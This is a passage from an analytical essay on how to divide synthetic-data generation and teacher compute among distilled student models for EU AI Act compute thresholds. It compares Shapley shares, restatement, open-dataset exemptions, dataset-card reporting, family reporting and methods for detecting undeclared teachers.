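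The shares also depend on how the developer divides its files. If it stores the 200 billion tokens that all three original students use in one file and the other 300 billion in a second, splitting each file's compute by tokens drawn gives A 5.83, B 2.83 and C 1.33. With a third file for the tokens that only A uses, the shares are 6.33, 2.33 and 1.33. Once the files are divided finely enough, splitting by tokens drawn gives the Shapley value, and dividing them further doesn't change the shares.

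This method is less suited to teacher training compute. Even the smallest student needs the whole teacher, so the Shapley value divides the 3.6e25 FLOP equally, at 1.2e25 each. C's total would be 1.21e25 FLOP and A's 1.27e25, although A draws two and a half times as many tokens. If the teacher also serves customers, each student's share depends on how many users the customers count as. The share is 9e24 FLOP if all the customers count as one user, and about 3.6e22 if a thousand customers count separately.

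Throwaway students also remain a problem, because a tiny student that used the whole dataset would lower A's share of the generation compute from 6.33 to 3.67. A definition in the European Commission's guidelines would prevent one version of this. It treats anything a developer builds from the same large pre-training run as the same model, so five fine-tuned versions of A would count as one user. A separately trained student would still count as another user, however small.

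### Figures that change after release

The Shapley value removes the effect of order only because the developer recalculates it whenever a student arrives. Changing a share already reported because another student has since used the same resource is called a *restatement*. If the students train in the order A, B, C, their shares change as follows, in units of 1e23 FLOP:

| Students so far | A | B | C | Sum |
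|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | – | – | 10 |
| A and B | 7 | 3 | – | 10 |
| A, B and C | 6.33 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 10 |

The shares add up to the teacher's compute at every stage, but A's share changes twice and B's changes once. If A had meanwhile become a teacher, its students' figures might have to change too.

EU law already requires something similar for the cost of chemical safety studies. Companies that register the same chemical must share the studies and their cost, a problem that prompted Dehez and Tellone's paper. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) requires their agreements to include a way to reimburse earlier participants when another company joins. A company must share the cost only of the information it needs for its own registration, and the agreement normally lists the cost of each item. If the companies can't agree on a formula, they pay equal shares. Applied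 study by study, these rules give the Shapley value.

Restatement under the chemical rules also requires long-term record-keeping. Companies must update their cost records every year and keep them for at least 12 years after the latest study is submitted. In their agreements, they must also consider whether to pay refunds that would cost more to process than the amount refunded.

The reimbursement rules work for chemicals partly because a company can still use a late refund. But a compute figure can have consequences on the day it is reported, and lowering it later may not undo them.

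### A threshold decision already made

In the EU, a developer may have to report a model well before anyone knows which other students will use the same data. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that it will. The guidelines call for developers to estimate a model's cumulative compute before its large pre-training run begins, so the duty to notify can arise before the model exists.

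The Commission does not divide generation compute, so restating a student's total cannot currently affect the duty to notify it. Restatement could matter if the Commission adopted the Shapley value. If the hypothetical developer had filtered more strictly, keeping one token in 30 instead of one in 2.5, producing the 500 billion kept tokens would have taken 1.2e25 FLOP. If A used them first, its total would be 1.2e25 FLOP, above the 1e25 threshold, and the developer would have to notify the Commission. A's total would then fall below the threshold, to 8.4e24 FLOP when B used the tokens and 7.6e24 when C did.

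Article 52 has no procedure for a model whose compute figure later falls below the threshold. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but it presents this argument with the notification and must base it on the model's own characteristics. A developer can also request reassessment after six months, but only if the Commission designated the model under a separate procedure. The Commission must keep its public list of systemic-risk models up to date, which might allow it to remove A, but the article sets no test for removal.

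A good reason to leave the decision in place is that the threshold is a way to identify models with advanced capabilities, and training B doesn't change what A can do. If restatement ended A's extra duties, A's developer could stop assessing its risks just because another model had used the same file.

Adding a student can only lower the existing students' shares or leave them unchanged, so it never pushes an older model over the threshold. Removing students from the list can push a model over, because the remaining students' shares may rise. If the regulator decided a year later that B and C were throwaways that should not count, A's total would rise from 7.6e24 back to 1.2e25 FLOP. If A had been released last and its developer had never notified the regulator, the two-week notification period might then start a year after A's release.

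Order matters again if a student's highest total at any point can trigger a duty. If the developer releases C, then B, then A, their totals on release are 4.8e24, 4.8e24 and 7.6e24 FLOP. None ever exceeds the threshold, so the developer never has to notify the Commission, even though the final shares are the same as when A is released first.

Such cases could soon matter in practice. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. The EU's AI Office, which enforces these duties, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

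### Freezing, limiting or publishing the changes

A rule could freeze each student's share at release, allow changes for a limited time, or keep the original figure and publish the current one beside it. Suppose student A is released in January, B in July and C the following March. The table shows the shares after C's release, in units of 1e23 FLOP.

| Treatment | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
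| Incremental charges, frozen at release | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley shares, frozen at release | 10 | 3 | 1.33 | 14.33 |
| Shapley shares, restated for 12 months after each release | 7 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 10.67 |
| Shapley shares, restated without limit | 6.33 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 10 |

Freezing shares is simplest for regulators and for anyone who has already quoted a figure, but it brings back the problems the Shapley value was meant to solve. Frozen incremental shares depend entirely on the order of use. Frozen Shapley shares are the same as those under the 1/*k* rule, so they add up to more than the total by the same amount.

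A 12-month window removes most of the excess here, because only C's effect on A falls outside it. It works well if most students appear soon after the dataset, but less well if the dataset stays in use for years. Developers would also have a reason to rush to train another student before the window closes, to reduce an earlier student's figure. A window doesn't help with the two-week notification duty, since A's developer would have to notify long before A's figure became final.

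The developer could publish both the release figure and the current one. For A, these would be 1.0e24 FLOP and 6.6e23 FLOP, including A's own training. The developer would also give the date of the current figure and the number of students used to calculate it. A threshold would apply to the release figure, which later students cannot change, while anyone adding up a company's compute would use the current figures. This takes more record-keeping than freezing the release figure, but it avoids reopening old decisions and counting the same compute several times.

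The developer does not need to publish every small change. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, and A's total falls by 29% when B arrives. That margin is meant for uncertainty in estimates, not for known changes, but the developer could also use it to decide when to restate a share. With a hundred students using the same data, a developer that restated the first student's share only when it had fallen more than 30% below the last published figure would do so 10 times instead of 99.

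A developer that publishes two figures can still lower A's release figure by releasing B and C first. A threshold could avoid this by using the compute that each student's data would have taken if it were the only student: 1e24 FLOP for A, 6e23 for B and 4e23 for C. These figures don't depend on the order or on later students, so they never need restating, but they add up to twice the compute the teacher used.

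The current figures have a different weakness, because calculating them requires a complete list of the students that have used the data. A developer can keep such a list for a private dataset, but not for one that anyone can download.

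## Open datasets that anyone can reuse without limit

If generating an open dataset took *G* FLOP and *n* students have used it, an equal split assigns *G*/*n* FLOP to each. But *n* is unknown because there is no list of users, and it can grow for as long as copies exist. Each student's share shrinks toward zero as *n* grows.

*It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the AI company Pleias and several universities, describes SYNTH, an open dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that fine-tuned models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Producing the final dataset took 6,145 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The paper divides these hours equally among the four models it presents, at 1,536 hours each, and notes that the share shrinks with each additional model. Unlike the official rules, this method divides generation compute, but the paper uses it to account for its own project and does not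 propose it as a rule for others.

Their count of four left out at least two training runs. They retrained one of the four models without SYNTH's reasoning text to find out what that text contributed. Months earlier, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues had trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on SYNTH to compare the dataset with seven others (*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, 2026). Counting both runs would lower the share from 1,536 hours to 1,024, and nobody knows how many other runs there have been.

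### The compute behind three open datasets

Some open datasets took far more work to make than others. The figures for FinePhrase and REWIRE come from Niklaus and colleagues, who made FinePhrase by rewriting web pages as tables, tutorials, math problems and lists of questions and answers.

| Dataset | Tokens | Models that wrote it | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 80 billion | Several fine-tuned models | 6,145 |
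| FinePhrase | 486 billion | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | About 14,700 |
| REWIRE | 400 billion | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | About 352,000 |

In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) present REWIRE, which uses Llama 3.3 to improve low-quality web documents. They kept the best-scoring 10% of the results. They acknowledge that REWIRE takes more compute than similar methods but argue that training several models on the data, for more passes each, can amortize it, though they don't say how many models.

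Converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires an assumption about the fraction of peak speed the chips achieved. Under the European Commission's guidelines, FLOP is the product of the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and this fraction. SYNTH did not record the fraction for every job and assumed 20%, which gives 4.4e21 FLOP. The same assumption gives about 1.0e22 FLOP for FinePhrase and 2.5e23 for REWIRE.

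These estimates could be several times too high or too low. The usual approximation, 2 × parameters × tokens, gives 2 × 1.7 billion × 486 billion = 1.7e21 FLOP for writing FinePhrase, a sixth of the estimate from GPU-hours. The approximation leaves out the compute for reading the original web pages, but the estimate from GPU-hours may also be too high, because the chips may have run well below 20% of their peak speed.

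The effect of the number of users is clearest for SYNTH's main test model, which has 594 million parameters. Its own training took about 5.6e20 FLOP and covered 158.3 billion tokens, about two passes through the dataset.

| Students that use SYNTH | Each student's share (FLOP) | Share as a multiple of this model's own training | Total for this model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4e21 | 7.8 | 5.0e21 |
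| 4 | 1.1e21 | 2.0 | 1.7e21 |
| 10 | 4.4e20 | 0.8 | 1.0e21 |
| 1,000 | 4.4e18 | 0.008 | 5.7e20 |

The number of users can also change which training data appears to take the least compute. The SYNTH researchers trained the same model separately on English Wikipedia, which took about 945 GPU-hours in total, and on a collection of educational PDFs, which took about 1,019. The version trained on SYNTH took 843 GPU-hours, plus its share of the compute used to generate the dataset. With four users, its total is 2,379 GPU-hours, more than twice that of either alternative. With 1,000 users, it is about 849, the lowest of the three.

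The three runs processed similar numbers of tokens, so the differences in their training hours mostly reflect how fast the jobs ran. SYNTH would have almost no advantage if compute were measured in FLOP, however many students used it. However, the model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests.

### Why nobody can count the users

Download counts can't replace a list of users. A laboratory can train fifty models on a file it downloaded once, and an automated test can download the same file every night without training any. The publisher's count also excludes downloads from copies on other sites.

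A student model can also use a dataset that its developers never downloaded. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of open reasoning datasets. One of them, OpenThoughts2-1M, includes 600,000 answers from another open collection, OpenR1-Math. Anyone who trains on OpenThoughts2-1M therefore also uses OpenR1-Math, and the publisher of OpenR1-Math has no way to know.

Even a complete list would not settle which training runs count. Guha and colleagues made the newest dataset in the series, OpenThoughts3, which contains the 1.2 million answers that Thinking Machines Lab used. They trained their own released model, OpenThinker3-7B, on it. They also fine-tuned a model on datasets from four other teams, solely to compare those datasets with their own. If such tests counted, the compute behind the datasets that researchers compare most often would be split into the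 smallest shares.

Counting students is much easier when a developer reports which models used which data. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity models described in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini trained on the same mix of 10 trillion tokens, and Trinity Large trained on a different one. Anyone dividing the compute behind the shared mix could start with Nano and Mini, then add an earlier model, AFM-4.5B, for the part of the mix that came from AFM-4.5B's dataset.

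### Charging users nothing

When the number of models that will use a dataset is unknown, the simplest approach is to count none of the dataset's compute toward them. Both the European Commission and Casper et al. do this for open data, but for different reasons.

The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This is a strong reason for text collected from the web, because a developer cannot tell which pages a model wrote or how much compute that took. It is weaker for a dataset like SYNTH, whose makers report that models wrote it and how many GPU-hours they used. But a rule that counted compute only for data labelled as synthetic would give publishers a reason to leave off the label and developers a reason to prefer unlabelled data.

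Casper and colleagues give two reasons for exempting free, open resources. First, records of where models and data came from are often inconsistent. For example, Niklaus and colleagues list SYNTH at 4,000 GPU-hours, while its makers list it at 6,145. Second, open resources provide a "zero-effort capability floor". Anyone can obtain the abilities they offer, so counting the compute behind them would not help a regulator find the developers that have something others lack. The Joint Research Centre's study goes further and excludes reusable text even if it is private.

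An exemption also gives nearly the same figure as splitting the compute equally among many users. With 780 student models, each one's share of SYNTH's compute would be about 1% of the test model's own training compute, too little to be worth calculating.

The drawback is that the total omits the generation compute. The test model's total would be 5.6e20 FLOP, although generating its training data took almost eight times as much. A reader comparing it with a model trained on ordinary web text would wrongly conclude that the two methods used the same amount of compute.

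### Charging the publisher, or every user

Another option is to assign all the generation compute to the publisher. The publisher decided to use the compute and has the records, and the amount assigned doesn't depend on what others do with the dataset. But compute figures usually belong to models, and a publisher may have no suitable model to assign the compute to. Niklaus and colleagues made FinePhrase for others to use, and they trained only small test models as students. The compute used to generate FinePhrase would have to appear in a figure for the whole organisation, like compute written off after a wrong forecast, and thresholds for individual models would not cover it.

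Charging every user in full also avoids the need to count users or restate the figure later. The figure includes all the compute that went into what the model learned from. However, a thousand students of SYNTH would together be charged 4.4e24 FLOP for work that took 4.4e21. The charge would also be far out of proportion for small models. SYNTH's smallest student, with 56 million parameters, took about 6e19 FLOP to train, and a full charge would add 73 times that.

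A full charge also wouldn't help much in identifying capable models. Niklaus and colleagues had different sizes of Gemma 3 rewrite the same source text and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student on each version. The student trained on the 1-billion-parameter model's text scored 15.31 on their combined benchmark, and the one trained on the 27-billion-parameter model's text scored 14.76. The larger model used about 27 times as much compute per token, so under a full charge the weaker student would have received a much larger charge for generation.

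### Dividing by a fixed number

A regulator could instead set a nominal number of users, such as 100, and count one-hundredth of an open dataset's generation compute toward each student trained on it. Because this number would be fixed by convention, developers could not inflate it as they could a forecast. Each student's figure would be final when the student is released, and two identical students would have the same figure regardless of which trained first.

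No single number of users suits every dataset. With the number set at 100, the rule would assign 4% of SYNTH's generation compute if only four students used it, and ten times the whole amount if a thousand did. A larger number would make overcounting less likely, but it would also make each student's share too small to matter. Even at 100, SYNTH would add only 4.4e19 FLOP to the test model's total, about 8% of the compute used in the model's own training.

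### Stating the compute on the dataset's card

The last option is to report the generation compute without dividing it. Publishers usually describe an open dataset in a short document called a dataset card. The card could state the compute used to generate the dataset, and each student's developer could list that figure separately from the student's total.

Such a line would fit in the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose, in which developers would describe each activity, explain how it relied on open resources and show how they calculated its compute. For an open dataset, a developer could add the name, the version and the number of tokens taken from it. Someone adding up the compute of many models could then count the compute for SYNTH only once, even if several models list it.

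The card would need more than one figure for SYNTH's compute, because the total depends on what is counted. Its makers used 10,804 GPU-hours for generation in all, including work during development, and 6,145 for the final dataset. The 6,145 hours exclude calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote 133 million tokens of examples for fine-tuning the models that produced SYNTH. Outsiders cannot calculate the compute for those calls, because Google has not published the model's size. A useful card would list these amounts separately and give the assumed 20% chip utilisation.

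The card should also cover rejected text, which users of the finished file cannot see. For private data, the Commission counts discarded samples but not failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discarded. If the card lists both, readers can apply either the Commission's rule or Casper and colleagues' broader one.

The table applies each option to the 594-million-parameter test model, assuming that 1,000 students use SYNTH.

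| Treatment of SYNTH's generation compute | Total for the test model (FLOP) | Charged across all 1,000 students (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Users pay nothing | 5.6e20 | 0 |
| Publisher bears everything | 5.6e20 | 0, with 4.4e21 in the publisher's own figure |
| Every user bears everything | 5.0e21 | 4.4e24 |
| Nominal 100 users | 6.1e20 | 4.4e22 |
| Separate line | 5.6e20, with 4.4e21 listed beside it | 0, with 4.4e21 on the dataset's card |

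Listing the generation compute on a separate line informs readers best, because it shows that compute without requiring a guess about the number of users. Thresholds apply to a single total, however, so developers still need a rule for whether that total includes the compute used to generate open data. Leaving it out is reasonable for outside users, but less reasonable for the developer that generated the data.

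### When the publisher trains on its own data

A blanket exemption for open datasets would let a developer lower its own model's compute figure by publishing the data. In the stricter-filtering variant of the earlier invented example, publishing the dataset before training student A would cut A's total from 1.2e25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, to 2.4e22 FLOP. The model and the developer's work would be the same in both cases.

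Casper and colleagues suggest an exception to prevent this. Regulators could still count an open resource if the same developer released it recently, for example within the six months before work on the new model began. They are mainly concerned that developers might publish partly finished components, such as a pre-trained base model, to keep them out of the count. The exception also covers datasets, and they define a developer to include organisations that formally work together.

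The Commission's guidelines have no such exception for data. Publishing a base model would not remove its compute from the total, because the total includes the compute used to train existing weights.

Publishing a dataset lets competitors train on it, which should discourage developers from releasing their most valuable datasets just to reduce a compute figure. The deterrent is weaker for data that competitors could easily make themselves or that will soon be out of date.

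Under the exception, a model's reported compute depends on who trained it. Suppose Pleias and an outside team each started training the same 594-million-parameter model soon after SYNTH's release. The resulting models would be identical, but Pleias would report 5.0e21 FLOP and the outside team 5.6e20. This difference suits a threshold aimed at developers' resources, since only Pleias used compute to generate the dataset, but it doesn't suit a threshold aimed at models' abilities.

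The six-month limit is arbitrary, but some limit follows from the argument about a capability floor. Once other developers have had time to train on the data, it no longer gives its publisher an advantage, so there is less reason to treat the publisher differently.

### When a private dataset becomes public

A developer may also publish a dataset after training its own students on it. The Commission's annex has no rule on which date determines whether data is publicly accessible. If publication retroactively changed the data's status, A's total in the original invented example would fall from 1.02e24 to 2.4e22 FLOP, and the compute used to generate the data would no longer count toward any student.

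The better reading is that the exemption should depend on whether the data was open when the student trained on it. Otherwise, a developer with a model just above a threshold could escape its duties by later releasing the data it had used. If a publisher withdraws a dataset, students that trained on it while it was open would keep their exemption. Casper and colleagues' version also excludes data published late, because it exempts only resources that already existed in open form.

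A rule for dividing compute could avoid counting an unlimited number of outside users by fixing the list of users on the day the dataset is published. If the developer published the invented dataset after training A, B and C, those three students' Shapley shares would become final and cover all the generation compute, and later students would be assigned none of it.

A cutoff at the publication date treats students on either side of it very differently. An exact copy of C trained one day after publication would have no share. The developer could also keep a large student off the list by publishing just before training it. Adding the developer's own students to the list for six months after publication would prevent this, in the same way as Casper and colleagues' exception.

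### Can anyone detect an undeclared teacher?

All these rules rely on developers to declare the data they used, and some developers have reasons not to. For example, several AI companies prohibit customers from training competing models on their outputs. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an outsider can identify a model's teacher from the model's answers alone, even after the model has been trained further.

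The SCOUT method compares grammar instead of content. It replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five of these labels. Models have recognisable habits. In the study, Llama 3.3 often divided its answers under headings such as "Step 1", while Qwen3-8B repeatedly wrote "let me". SCOUT averages the counts over many prompts to build a profile of each candidate teacher, and drops the patterns that all the candidates use about equally often.

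The method then measures how close the student's answers are to each profile. Some candidates' answers resemble those of most other models, so SCOUT adjusts each distance for how close the other candidates usually are to that profile. It selects the candidate with the smallest adjusted distance, but can leave the teacher unidentified if the runner-up is almost as close.

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on two of the students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and on twelve public models that other groups had developed from them. Ten of the twelve were trained further with reinforcement learning or self-play without new R1 text, and the other two were trained on more of R1's answers. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve from pools of ten candidates, on two sets of mathematics prompts and two sets of conversation prompts. It also correctly ruled out R1 as the teacher of the two base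 models DeepSeek had started from.

The rival method DistillDetect also identified all twelve on mathematics, but it needed a copy of each student from before distillation. When the researchers gave it a copy from after distillation, it identified only three. Outsiders often cannot get the earlier copy, so a method that needs only answers is more practical.

The twelve models all had the same teacher, and the correct answer was always among the candidates. A second experiment used 38 smaller students with three different teachers, tested immediately after distillation. SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 of the 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of the 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT declined to name a teacher for all 38 students. When they set the cut-off for declining without data from the teacher in question, correct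 decisions on mathematics fell from 74 of 76 to 58.

Jang and colleagues report that later fine-tuning on other text can make an earlier teacher impossible to identify with the methods they tested, though signs of a teacher survived reinforcement learning and training on people's preferences. Failing to detect a teacher therefore does not show that the developer never used one. SCOUT also often cannot identify which version of a model was the teacher, because successive versions write so similarly.

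Even a correct match would identify only the model that wrote the text, and a compute rule also requires the dataset and the number of tokens the student drew from it. Several open datasets can have the same teacher. R1 wrote the answers in OpenThoughts-114K, for instance, so a student that resembles R1 may have trained on that dataset, on another one with R1's answers, or on answers its developer collected directly from R1. For SYNTH, an auditor would need to include the fine-tuned models that wrote the text among the candidates.

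Detection is more useful for checking developers' declarations than for counting a dataset's users. If a developer declares that it used no teacher but its model closely matches R1, a regulator has grounds to request the training records, which can show which dataset the developer used and how much of it.

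## Whether the shares must add up to the original compute

Even if every developer declared its teachers and datasets accurately, a regulator or researcher would still have to choose between a conserving rule and a full charge. The students' shares add up to the compute the teacher used under a conserving rule, but to more than that under a full charge. The choice can determine whether a model falls above or below a threshold.

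### The argument for adding up

The argument for conserving rules has three steps:

1. The teacher uses the compute once, however many students train on the result.
2. A reader who adds up the figures for a group of models should get the compute that went into making them.
3. If each model has only one figure, this works only if the shares of a teacher's or dataset's compute add up to what it took.

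Adding up Lambert and Luccioni's energy figures for different students counts the teacher's energy more than once. The three sizes of student in their study used the same teacher-written text, but their table of energy by stage lists the full 10.6 kWh for generating it under each size. Adding the three entries gives 31.8 kWh, three times what the teacher used.

The extra 21.2 kWh also distorts comparisons between training methods. The published totals for the three students trained on teacher-written text are 16.65, 28.25 and 40.70 kWh, or 85.6 kWh in all. With generation counted once, the three took 64.4 kWh. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same three sizes took 61.1 kWh. Distilling all three therefore used about 5% more energy, but adding the published totals would suggest 40% more. Lambert and Luccioni present each total as the energy for a one-off run, which is correct for a single student.

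The excess grows with the number of students. *Compress-Distill* (2026), a study of shortening a teacher's reasoning text before students train on it, avoids the problem by reporting the shared work once for the whole project. Writing and compressing the text took about 424 hours on H100 chips, and the 55 student training runs took 281, for a total of 705. If every run's figure included all 424 hours, the total would be about 23,600. An equal split would add 7.7 hours to each run's own training, which averaged 5.1 hours. However, the figures for runs that used the uncompressed text would then include part of the 76 hours of compression.

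The requirement that readers be able to add up the figures is the most doubtful step. Researchers who assess the environmental impact of products over their whole life have debated a similar "100% rule", under which the impacts of all the world's products should add up to the world's total impact. Finnveden, Arvidsson and colleagues (2022) reject this rule in *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment* because assessments of different products can include the same impact. For example, the impact of burning diesel is included in assessments of the fuel, the truck that burns it, and a waste management system that uses the truck. They accept the rule only for a defined set of products, such as those that people consume directly, or everything one company sells if the company sets consistent rules for its assessments.

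The full set of students is known when a developer reports every student of a private dataset, but not when the dataset is open and some of its users are unknown. If the teacher also serves customers, the students' shares of its training compute should add up to less than the whole, even under a conserving rule, because the customers account for the rest.

### The argument for counting everything behind a model

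Economists describe data as non-rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes Paul Samuelson's definition of a good that one person can consume without leaving less for others. Rice is rival, because nobody else can eat a kilogram that someone has already eaten. Jones and Tonetti (2019) point out in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that any number of companies or algorithms can use a million labelled images at the same time.

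A student that trains on 500 billion tokens can learn from all of them, whether it is the only student or one of fifty. A regulator who applies a compute threshold to a model wants to know how much compute contributed to its abilities. Training another student on the same data doesn't change that amount, so on this view it shouldn't change the compute attributed to the first model either.

Suppose a developer uses 1.2e25 FLOP to generate a private dataset, then trains four students on all of it, using 6e24 FLOP for each student's own training. The developer uses 3.6e25 FLOP in total.

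| Method | Each student (FLOP) | Sum for all four (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Own training only | 6e24 | 2.4e25 |
| Equal split of generation compute | 9e24 | 3.6e25 |
| Full charge | 1.8e25 | 7.2e25 |

Only the equal split gives the right sum. But it also puts each of the four students below the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, although a single student would be far above it. With two students, each figure would be 1.2e25. With three, it would be exactly 1e25, and the EU presumes systemic risk only above that amount. Under an equal split, a developer that used 1.8e25 FLOP to make one model would therefore have a model above the threshold, while a developer that used twice as much to make four would not.

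The dataset's non-rivalry doesn't refute the argument for adding up, because that argument is about the compute used to make the dataset. Chip time is rival, like the hour of an accountant's time in Jones and Tonetti's example, since a chip generating text for one dataset can't do other work at the same time. Making a shared dataset therefore uses a rival resource once, after which any number of student models can use the non-rival result.

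A full charge can be understood as the compute a developer would need to make the model if nothing were shared. If the developer in the example had generated a fresh dataset for each student, it would have used 7.2e25 FLOP, the sum of the four full charges. A full charge is useful to a regulator who wants to know how much compute reproducing one of the models from scratch would take. But full charges don't show any saving from reuse, because a developer that generates the dataset once reports the same four figures as one that generates it four times.

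Splitting the compute rewards reuse, since each student's figure falls as more students use the data. Jones and Tonetti find that society can gain a great deal from wide use of data and that companies may hoard it for fear that competitors will overtake them. A lower compute figure would give companies a small reason to share. But this reward would be misplaced in a compute threshold, because it would reduce oversight of the models as their number grew.

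### Two figures for two questions

*Shared producer and consumer responsibility* (Lenzen, Murray and colleagues, 2007) describes the same conflict for ecological footprints, which measure the land area behind a product. In its example, a sand mine, a glass maker, a container maker and a food company produce food in a glass jar. Their own activities take up 8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 hectares, a total of 8.8. If each company and the final consumer also report all the land used upstream, their figures are 8, 8.4, 8.6, 8.8 and 8.8, which add up to 42.6.

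Lenzen and colleagues list three requirements that people drafting footprint standards wanted to meet: producers as well as consumers should have figures, nobody should count the same land twice, and each figure should cover the whole life cycle. They argue that, strictly speaking, only two of these can hold at once. If each company reports only the land it uses itself, the figures add up but leave out the land its suppliers use. If the final consumer reports everything, the figure is complete and nothing is counted twice, but the companies report nothing.

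For a shared dataset, even assigning the full amount to the final user fails. Only one person eats the jar of food, so that person's figure can include all 8.8 hectares without overlapping anyone else's. But all four students train on the whole dataset, so if the teacher's own figure were zero, the students' figures would still either overlap or leave out some of the compute behind the dataset.

This supports the view that the two arguments apply to different questions. Measuring how much compute a company or industry used requires figures that add up, while measuring how much went into one model requires a complete figure for that model. A developer could publish both. For each student in the example, these would be a full figure of 1.8e25 FLOP and a share of 9e24 FLOP.

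However, the second figure need not involve a split. Any shared resource could have its own line, as suits an open dataset. To get the total for one model, a reader would add its own 6e24 FLOP to the dataset's 1.2e25. To get the total for the company, a reader would add up the students' own training compute and count the dataset once, which gives 3.6e25. Neither calculation needs an allocation key, a forecast or a restatement. The risk of double counting is therefore a reason to keep records that let readers avoid it, but a reason to make shares sum to the total only where each model must have a single figure.

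Epoch AI's database already counts a shared base model's compute in the total for every model built on it. But Denain and Wu (2026) wanted totals for whole companies in their Epoch AI study, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, so they counted the base model's compute only once if a company had released both the base model and a fine-tuned version. They could do this because they knew which models shared a base.

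Readers would need the same information about teachers and datasets. Lambert and Luccioni propose registries where developers publish saved teacher outputs along with their version, the generation settings and the measured energy used to produce them. If each entry also had a FLOP figure and a permanent identifier, anyone adding up the compute of students from several companies could recognise a dataset that appeared more than once.

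A split is still useful when someone needs a figure for each model and the figures must add up to the total. For example, a company may charge its product teams for compute, or a publisher may want to put an energy label on each student. These users can agree on a rule for dividing the compute and accept that the result is partly a convention, but they should not use a model's share to describe how much compute produced that model.

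### Enforcement, small students and model families

A law can specify which of the two published figures a regulator compares with the threshold, as the EU already does with its narrow and wide counts. This answers the objection that a single number is easier to enforce because nobody can argue about which number applies. If there must be only one number, counting the full compute of the shared resources for each student model is simpler than counting a share. A developer can calculate the full count from records of the model and the resources behind it, but to calculate a share it must also know who else used those resources, including other companies.

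A more serious risk is that readers will mix the figures. Companies may quote the lower one, as happened with the $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3. Mixing the figures can also make a total look too large. In corporate climate reports, several companies can include the same indirect emissions in the Scope 3 category, while no two companies should report the same Scope 2 emissions. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Myth busting* warns that a total that counts emissions repeatedly will tend to look larger than one that counts them once. Adding the four students' full charges would have the same effect. Generation would appear to take 4.8e25 FLOP, twice as much as the students' own training, when it actually took half as much as that training.

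Another objection is that a full charge burdens small students of large teachers. Suppose the developer trains a fifth student, with 1 billion parameters, on all 500 billion tokens of the same dataset. Its own training takes 3e21 FLOP, but its full charge is slightly more than 1.2e25 FLOP, which is about 4,000 times as much and above the EU's threshold. A model of this size is unlikely to have the abilities the threshold is meant to detect.

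Splitting the compute would solve this only if there were enough other students. A minimum for the student's own training compute is a better solution because it doesn't depend on them. The EU's rules already have something similar. Only a general-purpose model can fall into the systemic-risk category, and the European Commission's 1e23 FLOP test for whether a model is general-purpose leaves out generation compute. The fifth student would fall below that threshold. So would student A from the original example, at 2.4e22 FLOP, even if strict filtering raised its wide count above 1e25. The Commission can still treat a model below 1e23 as general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile, which matters for distillation because the aim is to get a capable student from little training.

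Regulators could also apply the rules to families of models. Casper and colleagues raise this possibility because two models built on the same base often behave alike, so imposing the same requirements on both may be redundant. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a limited version, in which a developer with several variants of one foundation model above a threshold reports only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. The recommendation covers variants that a developer makes by training one pre-trained model further, so it would have to be extended to cover students trained separately on one teacher's text.

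With that extension, a family could consist of a teacher or dataset and all the students that one developer trains with it. The family's report would count the shared compute once, so nobody would have to divide it. In the four-student example, the family total would be 3.6e25 FLOP.

A regulator should compare a threshold for individual models with the highest full charge in the family, not with the family total, which rises with every student. The highest full charge is 1.8e25 FLOP for the four students. If two students each used 6e24 FLOP for their own training and shared a dataset that took 1e21 to generate, their family total would be about 1.2e25, but their highest full charge would be only 6.001e24. The family total would be useful for a separate threshold on developers' resources, or for adding up an industry's compute.

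The Commission's guidelines leave some doubt about where a family would begin, because they list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to define where a model starts and ends. They define a model by its large pre-training run, so a student with its own run is probably a new model. If students instead counted as part of their teacher's model, the teacher and students A, B and C in the original invented example would be a single model trained with 3.7e25 FLOP, assuming all the teacher's training counted.

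Family reporting works less well across companies. Denain and Wu note Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude models in a distillation campaign. A family that included both companies' models would have no common owner to report it. Casper and colleagues' definition of a developer covers formal partnerships, but MiniMax's extraction was not part of one.

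### When students become teachers

A student model can later teach another model. Suppose model X teaches Y and Y teaches Z, and each takes 1 unit of new compute, including any compute its teacher uses to write text for it. If each model's figure also includes the compute of all the models before it, the figures are 1, 2 and 3. They add up to 6, although the developers used only 3 units.

In a chain of *n* models that each take 1 unit of compute, the figures add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so the total for ten models is 55 for 10 units used. Branching makes the excess larger for the same number of generations. If X teaches two students and each of them teaches two more, the seven models' figures add up to 17 for 7 units used.

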